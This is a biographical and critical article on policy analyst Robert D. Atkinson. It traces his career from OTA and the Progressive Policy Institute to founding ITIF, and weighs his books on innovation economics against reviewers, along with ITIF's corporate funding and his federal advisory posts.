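# Robert D. Atkinson: his career, his economics and how he came to AI policy

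## What did Atkinson do before he founded ITIF?

Robert D. Atkinson is a Canadian-American policy analyst who writes about technology, productivity and economic growth. In 2006 he founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank for science and technology policy, and he was its president for the next twenty years. His staff page, ITIF's *Robert D. Atkinson*, lists him as a senior fellow, a position he has held since May 2026. He was 51 when he founded ITIF and had already worked for a federal standards agency, for Congress, for a small state in economic trouble and for a think tank of centrist Democrats. In each job he dealt in some way with what government should do when new technology restructures an economy.

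### A planner's training

Atkinson took a BA at New College of Florida in 1977, a master's degree in urban and regional planning at the University of Oregon in 1985, and a PhD in city and regional planning at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 1989. Reference works often call him an economist, and his subject is economic growth, but his doctorate is in planning. That field studies how places grow and decline, and how public bodies can influence this through land use, transport, housing and economic development. Planning departments began as schools of physical design and moved toward social science in the second half of the twentieth century. Their doctoral students draw on economics, geography and political science, and tend to end by asking what some government ought to do. A doctorate in economics centers on formal models of markets and the statistics for testing them.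 Atkinson's early work uses little of either and mostly examines institutions, industries and cases.

Two years after his doctorate, Atkinson published *Some States Take the Lead* (1991). Its date and subject suggest that it grew out of his research at Chapel Hill. American states had set up programs to develop technology firms, and most scholars wanted to know which policies the states had chosen and which of them worked. Atkinson studied how six states had arrived at their policies. He found that states with what he called an "active stewardship" mode of policy making built more effective programs than states that carried on with "business as usual." Six cases are too few to separate the effect of a good process from the other advantages of a well-run state. Atkinson kept the article's premise that governments can be good or bad at promoting technology, and that the difference lies partly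 in how they organize themselves to do it.

His first federal job dealt with the same material. At the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, he directed a clearinghouse on state and local efforts to promote technology and productivity. Congress had created the clearinghouse in the trade act of 1988. The Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations (1990) observed that worry about the competitiveness of American business was driving state and local experiments at the time. The clearinghouse's task under *15 USC 3704a* was to collect information on those experiments and pass it on to Congress, federal agencies, the states and business.

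Some biographies list a year at NIST, from 1989 to 1990, but the CV in European Forum Alpbach's *Robert D. Atkinson* omits NIST and dates the start of his next job to 1989. Brown University's *Rob Atkinson*, a conference biography from his Rhode Island period, confirms that he worked at NIST, so the first account is probably right.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

That next employer was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress had founded in 1972 to give its members their own source of analysis on science and technology. Congressional committees requested studies, and a staff team carried them out with help from paid contractors and an outside advisory panel. A wider group of reviewers checked the drafts, and the finished report gave Congress policy options to choose from. Atkinson worked there on the economic effects of environmental regulation and of defense spending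 cuts, and then led the project emphasized in his biographies, *The Technological Reshaping of Metropolitan America* (1995).

In May 1994 three committees, one in the Senate and two in the House, asked OTA to study how new technologies were changing America's metropolitan areas. Atkinson had a core staff of three analysts and a research assistant. The advisory panel had 22 members, among them two former mayors, a vice president of the National Urban League, and executives from Chase Manhattan Bank and the telephone company BellSouth. Nearly sixty people reviewed the drafts. None of them had to endorse the result, for which OTA took sole responsibility. The report came out in September 1995. Congress abolished OTA the same year, as the Lincoln Institute of Land Policy's *Communications Technology and Settlement Patterns* notes.

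People at the time talked a lot about the "information superhighway," but there was very little evidence on how it would affect the places where people lived and worked. Atkinson's team studied banking, insurance, securities, telecommunications, professional services, freight, wholesale trade and manufacturing. For each industry, they asked what had kept firms close to their customers and suppliers, and whether electronic links would make that closeness less necessary. They added a chapter on telework, computerized traffic systems and telecommunications networks, and used all of this to project ten to twenty years ahead.

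They concluded that firms would spread out mostly within metropolitan areas or to cheaper, mid-sized ones, and that the Internet would not repopulate the countryside. Companies were sending data entry and processing to small towns and overseas, but this routine work was the easiest to automate. Large and medium-sized metropolitan areas still had deep labor pools, frequent flights and firms that could learn from one another. Information technology also allowed a company to close its small-town branches and serve the same customers from a few big offices.

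Within metropolitan areas, the gains would go to the outer suburbs. By the mid-1990s the suburbs already held 57 percent of office space, up from 25 percent in 1970. Downtown business districts would keep the managers and professionals whose work depends on meeting face to face. The older neighborhoods around them and the inner suburbs would remain the weakest part of the metropolitan economy for at least two decades. Many of their residents lacked the schooling for downtown jobs, and the routine jobs they could have done were moving to suburbs they had trouble reaching. In *The Computer And The City*, an article written when the study was new, Marshall (2007) gave the example of facilities where rows of workers help computers elsewhere in the country route letters. He thought the study was one of the first to bring solid numbers to a subject full of speculation.

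Those numbers described what had happened better than they explained it. OTA conceded that nobody had definitively analyzed how government policy affects the shape of metropolitan areas, and that the size of the subsidies to suburban growth was largely unknown. It listed crime and racial segregation among the other causes of sprawl. Atkinson (1995) restated the findings under his own name in *Technology and the Future of Metropolitan Economies*, a paper for a workshop at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. He accordingly gave technology an "enabling role" alongside social and political causes.

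The Chicago paper also sets out the mechanism more fully. Technology can move economic activity in four ways:

- New infrastructure opens up new locations, as the interstate highways did for factories that had depended on rail and ships.
- Industries with different habits of location grow at different speeds. Legal jobs doubled between 1977 and 1987, and since law firms cluster downtown, the new jobs needed about 120 million square feet of offices, three times the stock of Chicago's business district.
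- Production methods change, and with them the land, labor and buildings that a firm needs.
- People themselves move, and local businesses follow them. Medical advances lengthened retirement and so helped to fill Florida and Arizona.

Atkinson placed these changes in a history borrowed from urban scholars who divide American urban development into an artisan city (1820 to 1870), an early industrial city (1870 to 1920), a mass-production metropolis (1920 to 1970) and a post-industrial metropolis since then. In this view, innovations arrive in clusters, and each cluster remakes the city. In his later books, he based a theory of growth on the same fifty-year cycle.

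OTA offered Congress eighteen options and graded each by its cost and by how much it would change the role of federal, state and local government. One was to tie part of cities' federal block grants to the cities' performance. Others would have paid for transport from inner cities to suburban jobs, helped to clean up contaminated industrial land, or taxed the incentives that states and cities used to lure companies from one another. None of the options would have slowed the spread of the technology, and the help would have gone to the people and places it left worse off.

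### Rhode Island

Atkinson next had a chance to apply these ideas as the first executive director of the Rhode Island Economic Policy Council. His CV dates the job to 1996 and 1997, but the Chicago paper, for a November 1995 workshop, already lists the council as his affiliation. The council was a nonprofit corporation that advised the governor and the legislature, with half of its money coming from the state and half from 24 companies. According to a notice by SSTI, an organization for state technology programs, Governor Lincoln Almond and Lawrence Fish, head of the bank Citizens Financial Group, were co-chairs, and the 19 board members came from business, labor, higher education and government. Atkinson later served on SSTI's board or advisory council.

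The council spent a year examining the state's economy. It found that Rhode Island had lost population every year of the decade and that, five years into a national recovery, the state's key economic indicators had still not regained their late-1980s peaks. SSTI's *Rhode Island Plan Calls for Action* describes the council's main proposals. The council wanted a Samuel Slater Technology Corporation, to help existing firms modernize and new ones bring technology to market, and a privately run fund to invest in young companies. It also proposed raising the research and development tax credit to 22.5 percent and merging separate technical assistance bodies into one service for manufacturers.

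How much of this became law is hard to establish. Atkinson's biographies describe a ten-point agenda, but SSTI counted nine recommendations. ITIF's current biography says he worked with the legislature and the executive "to successfully implement each element." An older one from Markle, *Robert D. Atkinson, PhD*, describes him as "working to successfully implement all ten proposals." Neither quite says that all ten passed, and both come from organizations to which he belonged.

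The best independent evidence concerns the Slater proposal. Providence Business News' *Editorials* later credited the council with creating a Slater Fund, along with Centers of Excellence. Providence Business News also reported that the legislature passed several business tax measures in July 1997. These were credits for training and for certain manufacturing equipment, and a capital gains tax exemption for executives of local public companies who sold stock. The council favored measures like these, but the newspaper did not attribute them to it. So at least one major proposal took effect, but the claim that the rest did depends on Atkinson's own biographies.

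### The Progressive Policy Institute

Atkinson resigned to lead a new initiative on science and technology at the Progressive Policy Institute (PPI) in Washington. Biographies date the move to either 1997 or 1998. His first PPI papers are from 1998, so he probably moved around the turn of the year.

PPI was the think tank of the Democratic Leadership Council, a group of centrist Democrats associated with Bill Clinton. It described its politics as a "Third Way" between liberals who defended the existing bureaucracy and conservatives who wanted to dismantle government. Atkinson became a vice president and directed its Technology, Innovation, and New Economy Project. Mark Warner, a venture investor who later became governor of Virginia and a US senator, chaired the project. Tom Daschle, the leader of the Senate Democrats, and Ted Waitt, the head of the computer maker Gateway, led its task force.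 The project's principles were that markets are the best drivers of innovation, but that public action "can and should create conditions in which innovation can flourish." Atkinson would soon call a similar view innovation economics.

The project's first large product was *The New Economy Index*, which Atkinson and Randolph Court, a former *Wired News* reporter, wrote for the Progressive Policy Institute in November 1998. They began by complaining that Washington still measured the economy with tools built for farms, factories and the business cycle. The monthly digest of indicators published by Congress's economic committee did not cover productivity until page 16. Atkinson and Court compiled an alternative set of indicators in three groups, which covered how the structure of the economy was changing, what the change meant for workers, and how well the country was laying foundations for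 growth.

Atkinson and Court reported that trade had risen from 11 percent of national output in 1970 to 25 percent in 1997, and that almost a third of all jobs appeared or disappeared each year. About 355,000 fast-growing companies, which they called "gazelles," had created 70 percent of net new jobs between 1993 and 1996. Yet productivity had grown by only about 1.25 percent a year through the 1980s and 1990s, and inequality had widened. To remedy this, they proposed speeding up the shift to a digital economy, with more public money for research, better training, and rules that did not hinder it. They also wanted government to deliver its own services electronically, where it had so far taken "little more than baby steps."

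The index closes with nine "myths," five of which Atkinson and Court attributed to pessimists about the new economy and four to optimists. One of the pessimists' myths is that technology destroys more jobs than it creates. Atkinson and Court answered with the history of farming. Tractors and hardier crops eliminated farm jobs but also made food cheaper. Households spent the savings on cars, appliances and entertainment, and those industries hired more workers. They concluded that technology changes which jobs exist and raises incomes but does not change the normal rate of unemployment. They also cited unemployment at its lowest in 25 or 30 years (the text gives both figures). A low rate in a boom year is weak support for a claim about the long run. The farming case is stronger, but it applies to other technologies only if people spend what they save on things that still take human labor to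 produce.

Atkinson and Court's second reply was that wages had stagnated because productivity had, and that corporate greed explained little of it. Productivity rose 35 percent and wages 31 percent between 1963 and 1973, but between 1985 and 1995 productivity rose only 9 percent and wages 6 percent. Wage growth did slow along with productivity growth, as they argued, but it also fell from nearly nine tenths of productivity growth in the earlier decade to about two thirds in the later one. Their calculation about profits is more persuasive. They found that if the whole increase in the share of national income going to dividends had gone to workers instead, wages would have grown by 20 percent between 1978 and 1997 rather than 16 percent.

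Atkinson and Court also criticized the optimists. They rejected the idea that government should simply get out of the way, and they treated inequality as a danger: since 1980, incomes had risen 58 percent for the richest 5 percent of households and less than 4 percent for the bottom 60 percent. Other PPI papers from 1998 proposed specific programs. In one, Atkinson called for regional alliances to train workers in the skills local firms needed. By the time the index appeared, members of both houses of Congress had introduced bills to fund them.

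He then applied the method to the states in a *State New Economy Index*, which ranked them on how well they were adapting. Rhode Island trailed much of the country in education, funding for new companies, and Internet connections for schools and government, and Providence Business News used the result to urge the state's politicians to act. The advice to states was to give up "giveaways, tax holidays," and other lures for business, and to invest in skills and innovation instead. Atkinson's team had already criticized such bidding wars at OTA. When he left PPI in 2006, he took the series with him. *Why Some States are New Economy States* (Andes, 2010), on PPI's website, presented that year's edition, which had 26 indicators, as an ITIF publication.

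## What do his books argue about technology and growth?

Atkinson set out his economics in four books between 2005 and 2018. A fifth, *Technology Fears and Scapegoats* (2024), applies it to popular worries about technology. He judges an economy mainly by its productivity, or output per hour worked, because growth compounds over time.

If output per hour grows at a yearly rate g, it doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. At 1 percent that takes about 70 years. At 3 percent it takes about 23, and after 70 years output per hour is nearly eight times its starting level. An economy that grows at 2 percent instead of 2.5 will produce about 22 percent less per hour after fifty years. If removing a badly designed tax raises output by 2 percent once, half a point of extra annual growth overtakes that gain in about four years. Atkinson therefore counts anything that slows innovation as a large loss, even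 if nobody notices it at the time. But this arithmetic cannot show which policies change the growth rate, and most of his critics disagree with him about that.

### Long waves

Atkinson wrote the first book while he was at PPI. Its thesis, according to the summary in ITIF's *The Past and Future of America's Economy* (2005), is that growth comes in waves of about fifty years. He took the idea from the Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter. Each wave begins when a cluster of new technologies appears and companies reorganize around it. Productivity grows quickly while the technologies spread. Eventually markets fill up, engineers run out of large improvements, and growth slows until the next cluster becomes cheap and reliable enough to take over. Work, cities and government change along with the technology.

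Richard Devens, a former editor of the *Monthly Labor Review*, gave approximate dates for the waves in his review for that journal, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Innovation and economic growth* (2011):

- 1840 to 1890: small workshops and local manufacturers, with steam power.
- 1890 to 1940: factories, with cheap steel, precision machine tools and electricity.
- 1940 to 1990: national corporations and mass production, with electronics and chemicals.
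- Since the 1990s: a global "knowledge-based" economy, with microprocessors, software and the Internet.

Atkinson's main evidence is the slump in productivity growth between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, which he thought conventional economics could not explain. In his account, mass production had reached its limits, and computers were still too slow to replace it. A desktop processor ran at about 25 megahertz in 1990, against more than 3,200 when he was writing. He also pointed to the fall in patents from 78,000 in 1971 to 48,000 in 1979. He concluded that government should stop focusing on the business cycle and promote productivity directly, through research, digital technology, skills, entrepreneurship and competitive markets. The new wave was still young, so he expected output and wages to grow robustly for "the next decade or two."

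ITIF concedes in its summary that most conventional economists reject long waves driven by technology. The economic historian Alexander Field explained some of the reasons in a review for the Independent Institute. Atkinson had attributed the Great Depression to the exhaustion of an older set of technologies. If he were right, growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labor and capital do not account for, should have been slow in the 1930s. Field found in his own research that it was faster between 1929 and 1941 than in comparable periods of the twentieth century. He also objected that Atkinson's explanation of the slump after 1973 "is simply an assertion," because the only evidence for exhaustion was the slump itself.

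The patent figures partly answer that second objection because they are a separate measure. But patent grants depend on how fast the patent office works as well as on how much people invent. Atkinson could also treat the advances of the 1930s as the beginning of the mass-production wave. Productivity would then no longer rise and fall with the waves as he dated them, and it would be hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

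The transitions between waves in the book come about twenty years later than those between the urban eras in his Chicago paper. Cities and production need not change at the same time, so the two sets of dates do not contradict each other. Still, four waves with flexible start and end dates are very little data from which to infer a regular cycle.

The forecast also did poorly. Field noted that output per hour had been growing by more than 4 percent a year at the time, which made Atkinson's optimism look reasonable. American productivity growth then slowed in the mid-2000s and stayed low through the 2010s, when the new wave should have been at its strongest. Good evidence shows that particular technologies, such as electricity and computing, take decades to spread and that companies must reorganize to benefit from them, but the fifty-year rhythm is much more doubtful. Field would have given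 the book a "mediocre grade" as economic history, but he thought its policy chapters were stronger and that it compared well with most think-tank books.

### Innovation economics against its rivals

In *Supply-Side Follies*, Atkinson (2006) turned from history to George W. Bush's policies. Supply-side economists hold that lower taxes on income and investment make an economy grow faster. Atkinson argued that a knowledge economy needs more than tax cuts for the richest investors, and that the Democrats' older remedy of stimulating demand would not meet its needs either. The tax economist Joel Slemrod endorsed the book, recommending its counterarguments to the claims that Bush's tax cuts had stimulated growth and might even have paid for themselves. Endorsements are meant to sell books, but Field had independently called the same critique in the earlier book "well done and on target."

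Atkinson also warned that supply-side policy was setting the country up for a major downturn. A deep recession began fourteen months after the book came out, but that does little to confirm his diagnosis, because he later offered others. During the 2008 financial crisis, he argued in *Innovation Nation* that a belief in unfettered markets was to blame because it had let lenders pass bad mortgages on to other investors. By 2012 he was also blaming weak innovation. These causes could all have contributed, but he did not show how much each one mattered.

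His alternative was innovation economics. Its fullest short statement is by Atkinson and Audretsch (2008), in *Economic Doctrines and Policy Differences*, a brief he wrote with the economist David Audretsch. They compared four doctrines that they thought were competing for influence in Washington:

| Doctrine | What causes growth | What government should do |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative neoclassical (supply-side) | Saving and the accumulation of capital | Cut taxes on income and wealth |
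| Liberal neoclassical | Saving and the accumulation of capital | Reduce deficits or run surpluses, and help poorer people save |
| Neo-Keynesian | Demand for goods and services | Spend to maintain demand, and share the gains fairly |
| Innovation economics | New technology, knowledge and better ways of organizing work | Support research, skills and digital technology, often in partnership with business |

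Both neoclassical camps also judge policy by allocative efficiency, which an economy achieves when prices reflect costs and resources go where people value them most. By that standard, a tax break for research is suspect because it steers companies toward one activity. Atkinson supports such breaks because he cares more about how quickly the economy finds new things to produce than about how well it allocates the resources it has. Atkinson (2014) wrote in *Understanding and Maximizing America's Evolutionary Economy* that the American economy of 2014 was "different, not just larger," than that of 2013.

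How much he would have government do is less clear. In the brief, Atkinson and Audretsch wrote that markets relying on prices alone "will not always be as effective" as good public-private partnerships. Few economists would dispute that, since a company that pays for basic research often cannot stop others from using the results. A month later, in The Globalist's *Building a 21st Century Economic Framework* (2008), Atkinson wrote that such markets "will always be less effective," a far stronger claim that examples of successful partnerships cannot establish. In his review, Devens pointed out that private markets may invest too little in research, but companies that lobby for public money may not direct it any better. He also doubted that the National Innovation Corporation, an agency Atkinson had proposed to bring federal technology programs together, was the right way to organize the work.

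Atkinson's account of his opponents is also open to challenge. Field pointed out that the standard model of growth, by Robert Solow of MIT, does not treat capital as the main driver of growth. In that model, saving more makes a country richer, but only technical progress keeps output per worker rising in the long run. Atkinson and Audretsch in effect had a reply: Solow left technical progress unexplained, so governments could not use his model to work out how to speed it up. That is a fair criticism of the model but not of economics as a whole, because economists such as Paul Romer had since built theories in which investment in knowledge drives growth. Atkinson and Audretsch relied on Romer's work and gave its usual name, "endogenous growth theory," as another name for innovation economics. They really disagreed with Washington's policy advisers, who in their view had not absorbed this work.

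His dismissal of Keynes held up less well. In his 2005 book, Atkinson treated managing recessions as a concern of the old economy. Devens, reviewing the book after the crash, remarked that someone had once again announced the death of the business cycle "prematurely," and added that innovation policies work better in a stable economy. Companies cut investment when their customers disappear, so a government that wants more innovation also has a reason to prevent deep recessions.

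### Countries as rivals

The third book, *Innovation Economics* (Atkinson and Ezell, 2012), argued that countries were competing for innovative industries and that the United States, which had no real innovation policy, was losing. Atkinson wrote it with Stephen Ezell, his colleague at ITIF. He told Julia Fraser of Intellectual Property Watch that the book grew partly out of visits from foreign delegations, who asked how America had achieved its "miracle" and then described policies of their own that were far more ambitious than anything in Washington.

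In *Author Interview* (Fraser, 2014), Atkinson distinguished policies that add to the world's innovation, such as research parks and technical education, from "innovation mercantilism," which takes innovation from others. His example was a Chinese plan to limit government purchases to products in official catalogues. A foreign company could have its products listed only if it manufactured in China and handed over its intellectual property. For the United States, he recommended changes in "trade, technology, talent and tax," including stricter enforcement of trade rules, research institutes modeled on Germany's Fraunhofer network, better technical training and a larger tax credit for research. He said America's credit had been the world's most generous 25 years earlier and had since fallen to 27th.

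Some of his evidence depends on the starting date. Atkinson told Fraser that America produced fewer engineers with bachelor's degrees than it had 25 years earlier. A reader, Gabriel Michael, linked to federal statistics and replied that the comparison failed for almost any other span, including 20 or 30 years.

The evidence on manufacturing is more substantial. Many economists thought factories had lost jobs because machines had made them more efficient, as had happened on farms. Atkinson and Ezell replied in *Innovation Economics* (2012), in a passage the economist Tyler Cowen quoted on his blog Marginal Revolution. Manufacturing productivity rose 56 percent in the 1990s while employment fell 1 percent, but in the 2000s productivity rose 61 percent and employment fell 32 percent. Since output is roughly employment multiplied by productivity, output must have grown by about 54 percent in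 the first decade and only about 9 percent in the second, so automation alone cannot explain the lost jobs.

Even that 9 percent makes the sector look stronger than it was. Cowen observed that much of the recorded growth in computers reflected better quality rather than a larger industry. Excluding computers, manufacturing's contribution to national output fell 6 percent between 2001 and 2010. These figures seriously weaken the automation explanation, but they do not show that foreign governments caused the decline. The decade ended just after a severe recession, which hit some of the weakest industries, such as cars, especially hard.

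Cowen thought the book worth engaging with but "far more mercantilist than I feel comfortable with." His discomfort reflects an old objection that countries, unlike companies, do not compete with one another. Ford may sell fewer cars if Toyota sells more, but if Japan becomes more productive, Americans can buy better goods for less and sell to richer customers. American living standards still depend mostly on American productivity. Paul Krugman is the best-known defender of this view, and *Do we need a more venturesome economy?* attributes it to the business scholar Amar Bhidé as well.

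Atkinson answered in an essay for the think tank American Compass that anyone who looks at China's challenge knows competitiveness is real, but this restates his position. A better answer comes from The Economist's *Why America cannot see that it is losing traction* (2012), a review that found the book "valuable." Innovation depends on fragile networks of companies, suppliers and skilled people, so a foreign subsidy can do lasting damage to another country's industry even if it never benefits the country that pays for it. This supports defending against particular practices, but it does not show that trade in general is a race. Lynn and Salzman went further in *Technology Globalization and Techno-nationalism* (2022) and argued that policies built on zero-sum assumptions about technological leadership have proved futile.

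Atkinson became more committed to the national view. By 2020 he and the writer Michael Lind were calling their approach "national developmentalism." According to ITIF (2020), its central question is how well economic policy helps enterprises become more innovative and efficient. His recent work on China starts from the same question.

### Large firms and small ones

Lind also co-wrote the fourth book, *Big Is Beautiful*. Atkinson and Lind (2018) argued that large companies do more than small ones for productivity, innovation and wages, and that politicians of both parties favor small business out of nostalgia for a nation of independent farmers and shopkeepers. They wanted "size neutral" policy, with no special exemptions or subsidies for small firms.

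In his first book, Atkinson had put entrepreneurs rather than large companies at the center of the new economy, and described the "big, inflexible institutions" of the 1970s as part of the problem. But he had already defended some mergers in *Innovation Nation*. He noted that when three companies each own one section of a railway line, a single owner may serve the public better. He also argued that in industries such as software and semiconductors, where each extra unit costs little to make, larger companies can cut costs and reinvest more in research.

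On jobs, Atkinson and Lind mainly dispute a 1979 study by David Birch of MIT, which reported that firms with fewer than 100 employees had created more than 80 percent of new jobs between 1969 and 1976. *Debunking the Myth of Small Business Job Creation*, an extract from their book, notes that Birch later called this a "silly number." When Catherine Armington tried to replicate his work for 1976 to 1982, she got 56 percent, much closer to small firms' share of existing jobs. Small firms also destroy many jobs when they fail. According to the entrepreneurship scholar Scott Shane, it takes 43 startups to produce one company that employs anyone besides its founder ten years later.

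The most useful review of *Big is Beautiful* is by Ryan Decker (2019), an economist at the Federal Reserve Board who was writing in his own name. Decker agreed that small firms do not deserve their reputation for creating jobs, because a firm's size does not predict how fast it will hire once researchers allow for its age. But young firms create a disproportionate share of jobs, and most young firms are small. A few become the next Microsoft or Google, and nobody can reliably pick them in advance, so a policy that makes life harder for small firms may stop some of them from growing.

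Atkinson and Lind acknowledged in the extract that a firm's age matters more than its size, but answered that most startups fail or stay tiny. That is true of the typical startup, but Decker's argument rests on the exceptional ones. Atkinson and Lind also played down the decline in new firms as a loss of businesses that would never have grown, but Decker cited research showing that fewer high-tech firms had started since 2000 and that fast-growing young firms had become rarer.

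Atkinson and Lind reported an unreliable figure for what large companies pay, that their workers earned on average 54 percent more than those at companies with fewer than 100 workers. Stacy Mitchell, a campaigner for independent business whom the book criticizes, is a partisan in this dispute, but her objection to the data is specific. She found in Washington Monthly's *The Truth About Big Business* (2018) that the data described establishments, or single workplaces, rather than companies. A Gap store with thirty employees therefore counted as small, and its low wages pulled down the average for small business. Mitchell accepted that big firms pay more on average even with the right data, but by a much narrower margin, and said the difference disappears for workers in the bottom half of the income distribution.

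The claim about productivity has better support. Decker confirmed that larger firms are more productive on average and that their productivity grows faster. But efficient companies tend to win customers and become large, so the averages do not show how much size itself contributes. Mergers offer a more direct test because they make a company bigger immediately. Decker cited Bruce Blonigen and Justin Pierce's study of American manufacturing from 1997 to 2007, which found that mergers raised prices without improving productivity. Retail consolidation in the 1980s and 1990s, however, may have helped consumers. Decker also thought the evidence that large companies were using market power to harm consumers was weaker than many economists believed.

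He was less persuaded that the policies in the book were neutral. Complying with a regulation often costs a company of ten people nearly as much as a company of a thousand, so ending exemptions for small firms favors large ones. Atkinson and Lind also proposed subsidies to help big American corporations compete with state-backed foreign companies. That proposal openly favors size, although they disclaim any "big-is-beautiful orthodoxy" in the extract. It follows more naturally from the rivalry between countries in *Innovation Economics* than from a rule of treating all firms alike.

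## How did he build ITIF, and whom has he advised?

Atkinson opened ITIF in March 2006. Nextgov's *New technology policy think tank established* (2006) described the think tank as a partnership with the IT Industry Council, a trade association that lobbies for large technology companies. Two former members of Congress, the Republican Jennifer Dunn and the Democrat Calvin Dooley, became co-chairs. Dooley, who by then ran the Food Products Association, promised that ITIF would be an independent voice in debates on technology policy.

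In its first tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2007), ITIF reported receiving $609,000 in contributions and spending $325,906 in the year to February 2007. It had four employees and a board of five: Atkinson, Dunn, Dooley, the innovation scholar David Hart, and the treasurer, Rhett Dawson, who was president of the IT Industry Council. The return does not list the donors, but early backers included Cisco, IBM, eBay and a union, the Communications Workers of America.

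ITIF said its mission was to promote policies that advance innovation and productivity "internationally, in Washington, and in the states." Much of this continued Atkinson's work at PPI. In its first year, ITIF published more than 14 reports, on subjects including the research tax credit, offshoring and online contact lens sales. Using an old PPI phrase, it also proposed a "third-way" solution to the dispute over net neutrality, the principle that Internet providers should treat all traffic alike.

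The later figures below come from ITIF's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2012), ITIF's return for 2018, and Siviq's *Information Technology and Innovation*, a compilation of tax filings.

| Year ending in February | Revenue | Spending | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $0.61 million | $0.33 million | 4 |
| 2012 | $3.41 million | $2.48 million | 11 |
| 2018 | $3.74 million | $3.90 million | 27 |
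| 2025 | $5.80 million | $6.93 million | 47 |

The later employee counts include everyone who worked there at any time in the year, so they somewhat overstate the size of the staff. Revenue peaked at $8.25 million in the year to February 2022 and then fell for three years. In the third year of decline, ITIF ran a deficit of $1.12 million but still had net assets of $8.64 million.

As it grew, ITIF set up specialized centers. It lists eight, on a page that gives the total as seven. They cover data, clean energy, competition policy, life sciences, industrial strategy, foreign restrictions on American technology companies, and innovation in Canada and South Korea. Daniel Castro, who joined in 2007, directed the Center for Data Innovation, which promotes the use of data and works on AI. ITIF says a 2019 law on publishing federal data reflected one of the center's proposals.

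ITIF also calls itself the world's top think tank for science and technology policy. It bases this on the Global Go To Think Tank Index, which James McGann ran at the University of Pennsylvania until his death in 2021. McGann asked think tanks, academics, journalists, donors and officials to nominate and rank institutions, so a high rank meant a good reputation among those who replied. The ranking did not measure whether the research was correct or whether governments had acted on it. The last edition covered 2020, so the ranking was more than four years old when ITIF cited it in September 2025.

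### Who pays for ITIF?

ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists 61 donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, of which 55 are companies or trade associations, five are foundations and one is anonymous. The companies include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developer Anthropic, along with drug companies, telephone and cable operators, film studios and a railroad. ITIF does not say how much each donor gave, so an outsider cannot tell how much it depends on any one company. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* (2020) records a grant to ITIF of $100,000 over two years for general support.

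Donors also help govern ITIF. The board includes an Amazon vice president, according to ITIF's page *Shannon Kellogg*. Jason Oxman, the president of the IT Industry Council, is treasurer, a post Dawson once held. In the year to February 2025, ITIF paid the council $132,000 for personnel services and shared space. In 2019 the board included policy executives from Apple, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm, and a director from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group.

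ITIF counts 23 of its 24 voting directors as independent, which on a tax return mainly means that they take no substantial pay from the organization and do no significant business with it. An executive of a company that donates can qualify. ITIF's co-chairs have been more balanced by party than by outside interests. ITIF appointed Nancy Johnson, a former Republican representative then advising clients at the law firm Baker Donelson (ITIF, 2008), and Ron Kind, a former Democratic representative in the public policy practice at Arnold & Porter (ITIF, 2023).

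Critics infer that the money influences ITIF's conclusions. When ITIF complained in 2017 that technology journalism had become too pessimistic, Gizmodo pointed out in its headline that the group took money from the industry. Gizmodo argued that reporters were often too willing to believe what companies told them. Michael Knetter, then dean of the Wisconsin School of Business, agreed with ITIF's estimate that investment in information technology raised productivity three to five times as much as other investment, but advised some care because of who funded the work.

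ITIF answers that it follows an internal code of ethics that includes "editorial independence." It also cites ratings from Candid and Charity Navigator, but those organizations assess charities' disclosure and management and do not check research for bias. ITIF's positions are better evidence of whether it is independent. In one report, it argued that the long-term investments of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, all of which are on its list of supporters, "should be praised rather than excoriated."

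ITIF has also opposed some of its donors. Its report on digital piracy was the basis for two bills in 2011, the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act, which would have made Internet companies help cut off foreign websites that offered pirated films and music. Google and other Internet companies fought the bills, and Congress shelved them in January 2012. ITIF acknowledged that many of its supporters disagreed with its position. But film studios and record companies wanted the bills and stood to gain from them, and Disney, Universal Music and the Motion Picture Association are among ITIF's current supporters.

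Atkinson had defended new technology at PPI, so ITIF's donors did not need to change his mind. Companies give to people who already agree with them, but their money still affects which arguments get an organization like ITIF, with its 47 employees, to promote them.

### Appointments under five presidents

ITIF credits every administration from Clinton's to Biden's with at least one appointment:

| Administration | Body | Purpose |
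|---|---|---|
| Clinton | Commission on Workers, Communities, and Economic Change in the New Economy | Study how workers and places could adapt |
| George W. Bush | National Surface Transportation Infrastructure Financing Commission (chair) | Find ways to pay for roads and transit |
| Obama | National Innovation and Competitiveness Strategy Advisory Board | Advise on American competitiveness |
| Obama | National Advisory Council on Innovation and Entrepreneurship | Advise the Commerce Department |
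| Obama | China-U.S. Innovation Policy Experts Group (co-chair) | Support talks with China |
| Trump, first term | Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence | Provide experts for international work on AI |
| Biden | State Department committee on communications and information policy | Advise on international policy |
| Biden | Export-Import Bank's Council on China Competition | Advise on competing with Chinese exporters |

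These bodies could advise but not make rules. Clinton created the first one less than three months before leaving office, which gave it little time. Atkinson served on the Commerce Department's council from 2014 to 2016. *Robert Atkinson*, on the website of the department's Economic Development Administration, records his membership. He probably joined the State Department committee earlier than ITIF's list implies, because it already appeared in *Robert Atkinson*, an older biography from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, and in ITIF's January 2017 biography. The Biden administration may have reappointed him.

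The transport commission did the most substantial work. Congress created it in 2005 because fuel taxes no longer raised enough money for roads. The federal gasoline tax had stayed at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993 while construction costs rose and cars became more efficient. At that rate, a driver whose car gets 20 miles to the gallon pays 0.92 cents a mile, one whose car gets 40 pays 0.46 cents, and one with an electric car pays no gasoline tax, although all three use the same roads.

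In *Paying Our Way* (2009), Atkinson's commission recommended charging drivers by the mile, with a national system in place by 2020. Until then, it wanted Congress to raise the gasoline tax by 10 cents a gallon and the diesel tax by 15 cents, and to link both to inflation. A charge per mile would keep bringing in money as people switched to electric cars, and it could be higher on crowded roads. But it would cost more to collect than a fuel tax, and a system that records where people drive could threaten their privacy. It would also give people less reason to buy an efficient car.

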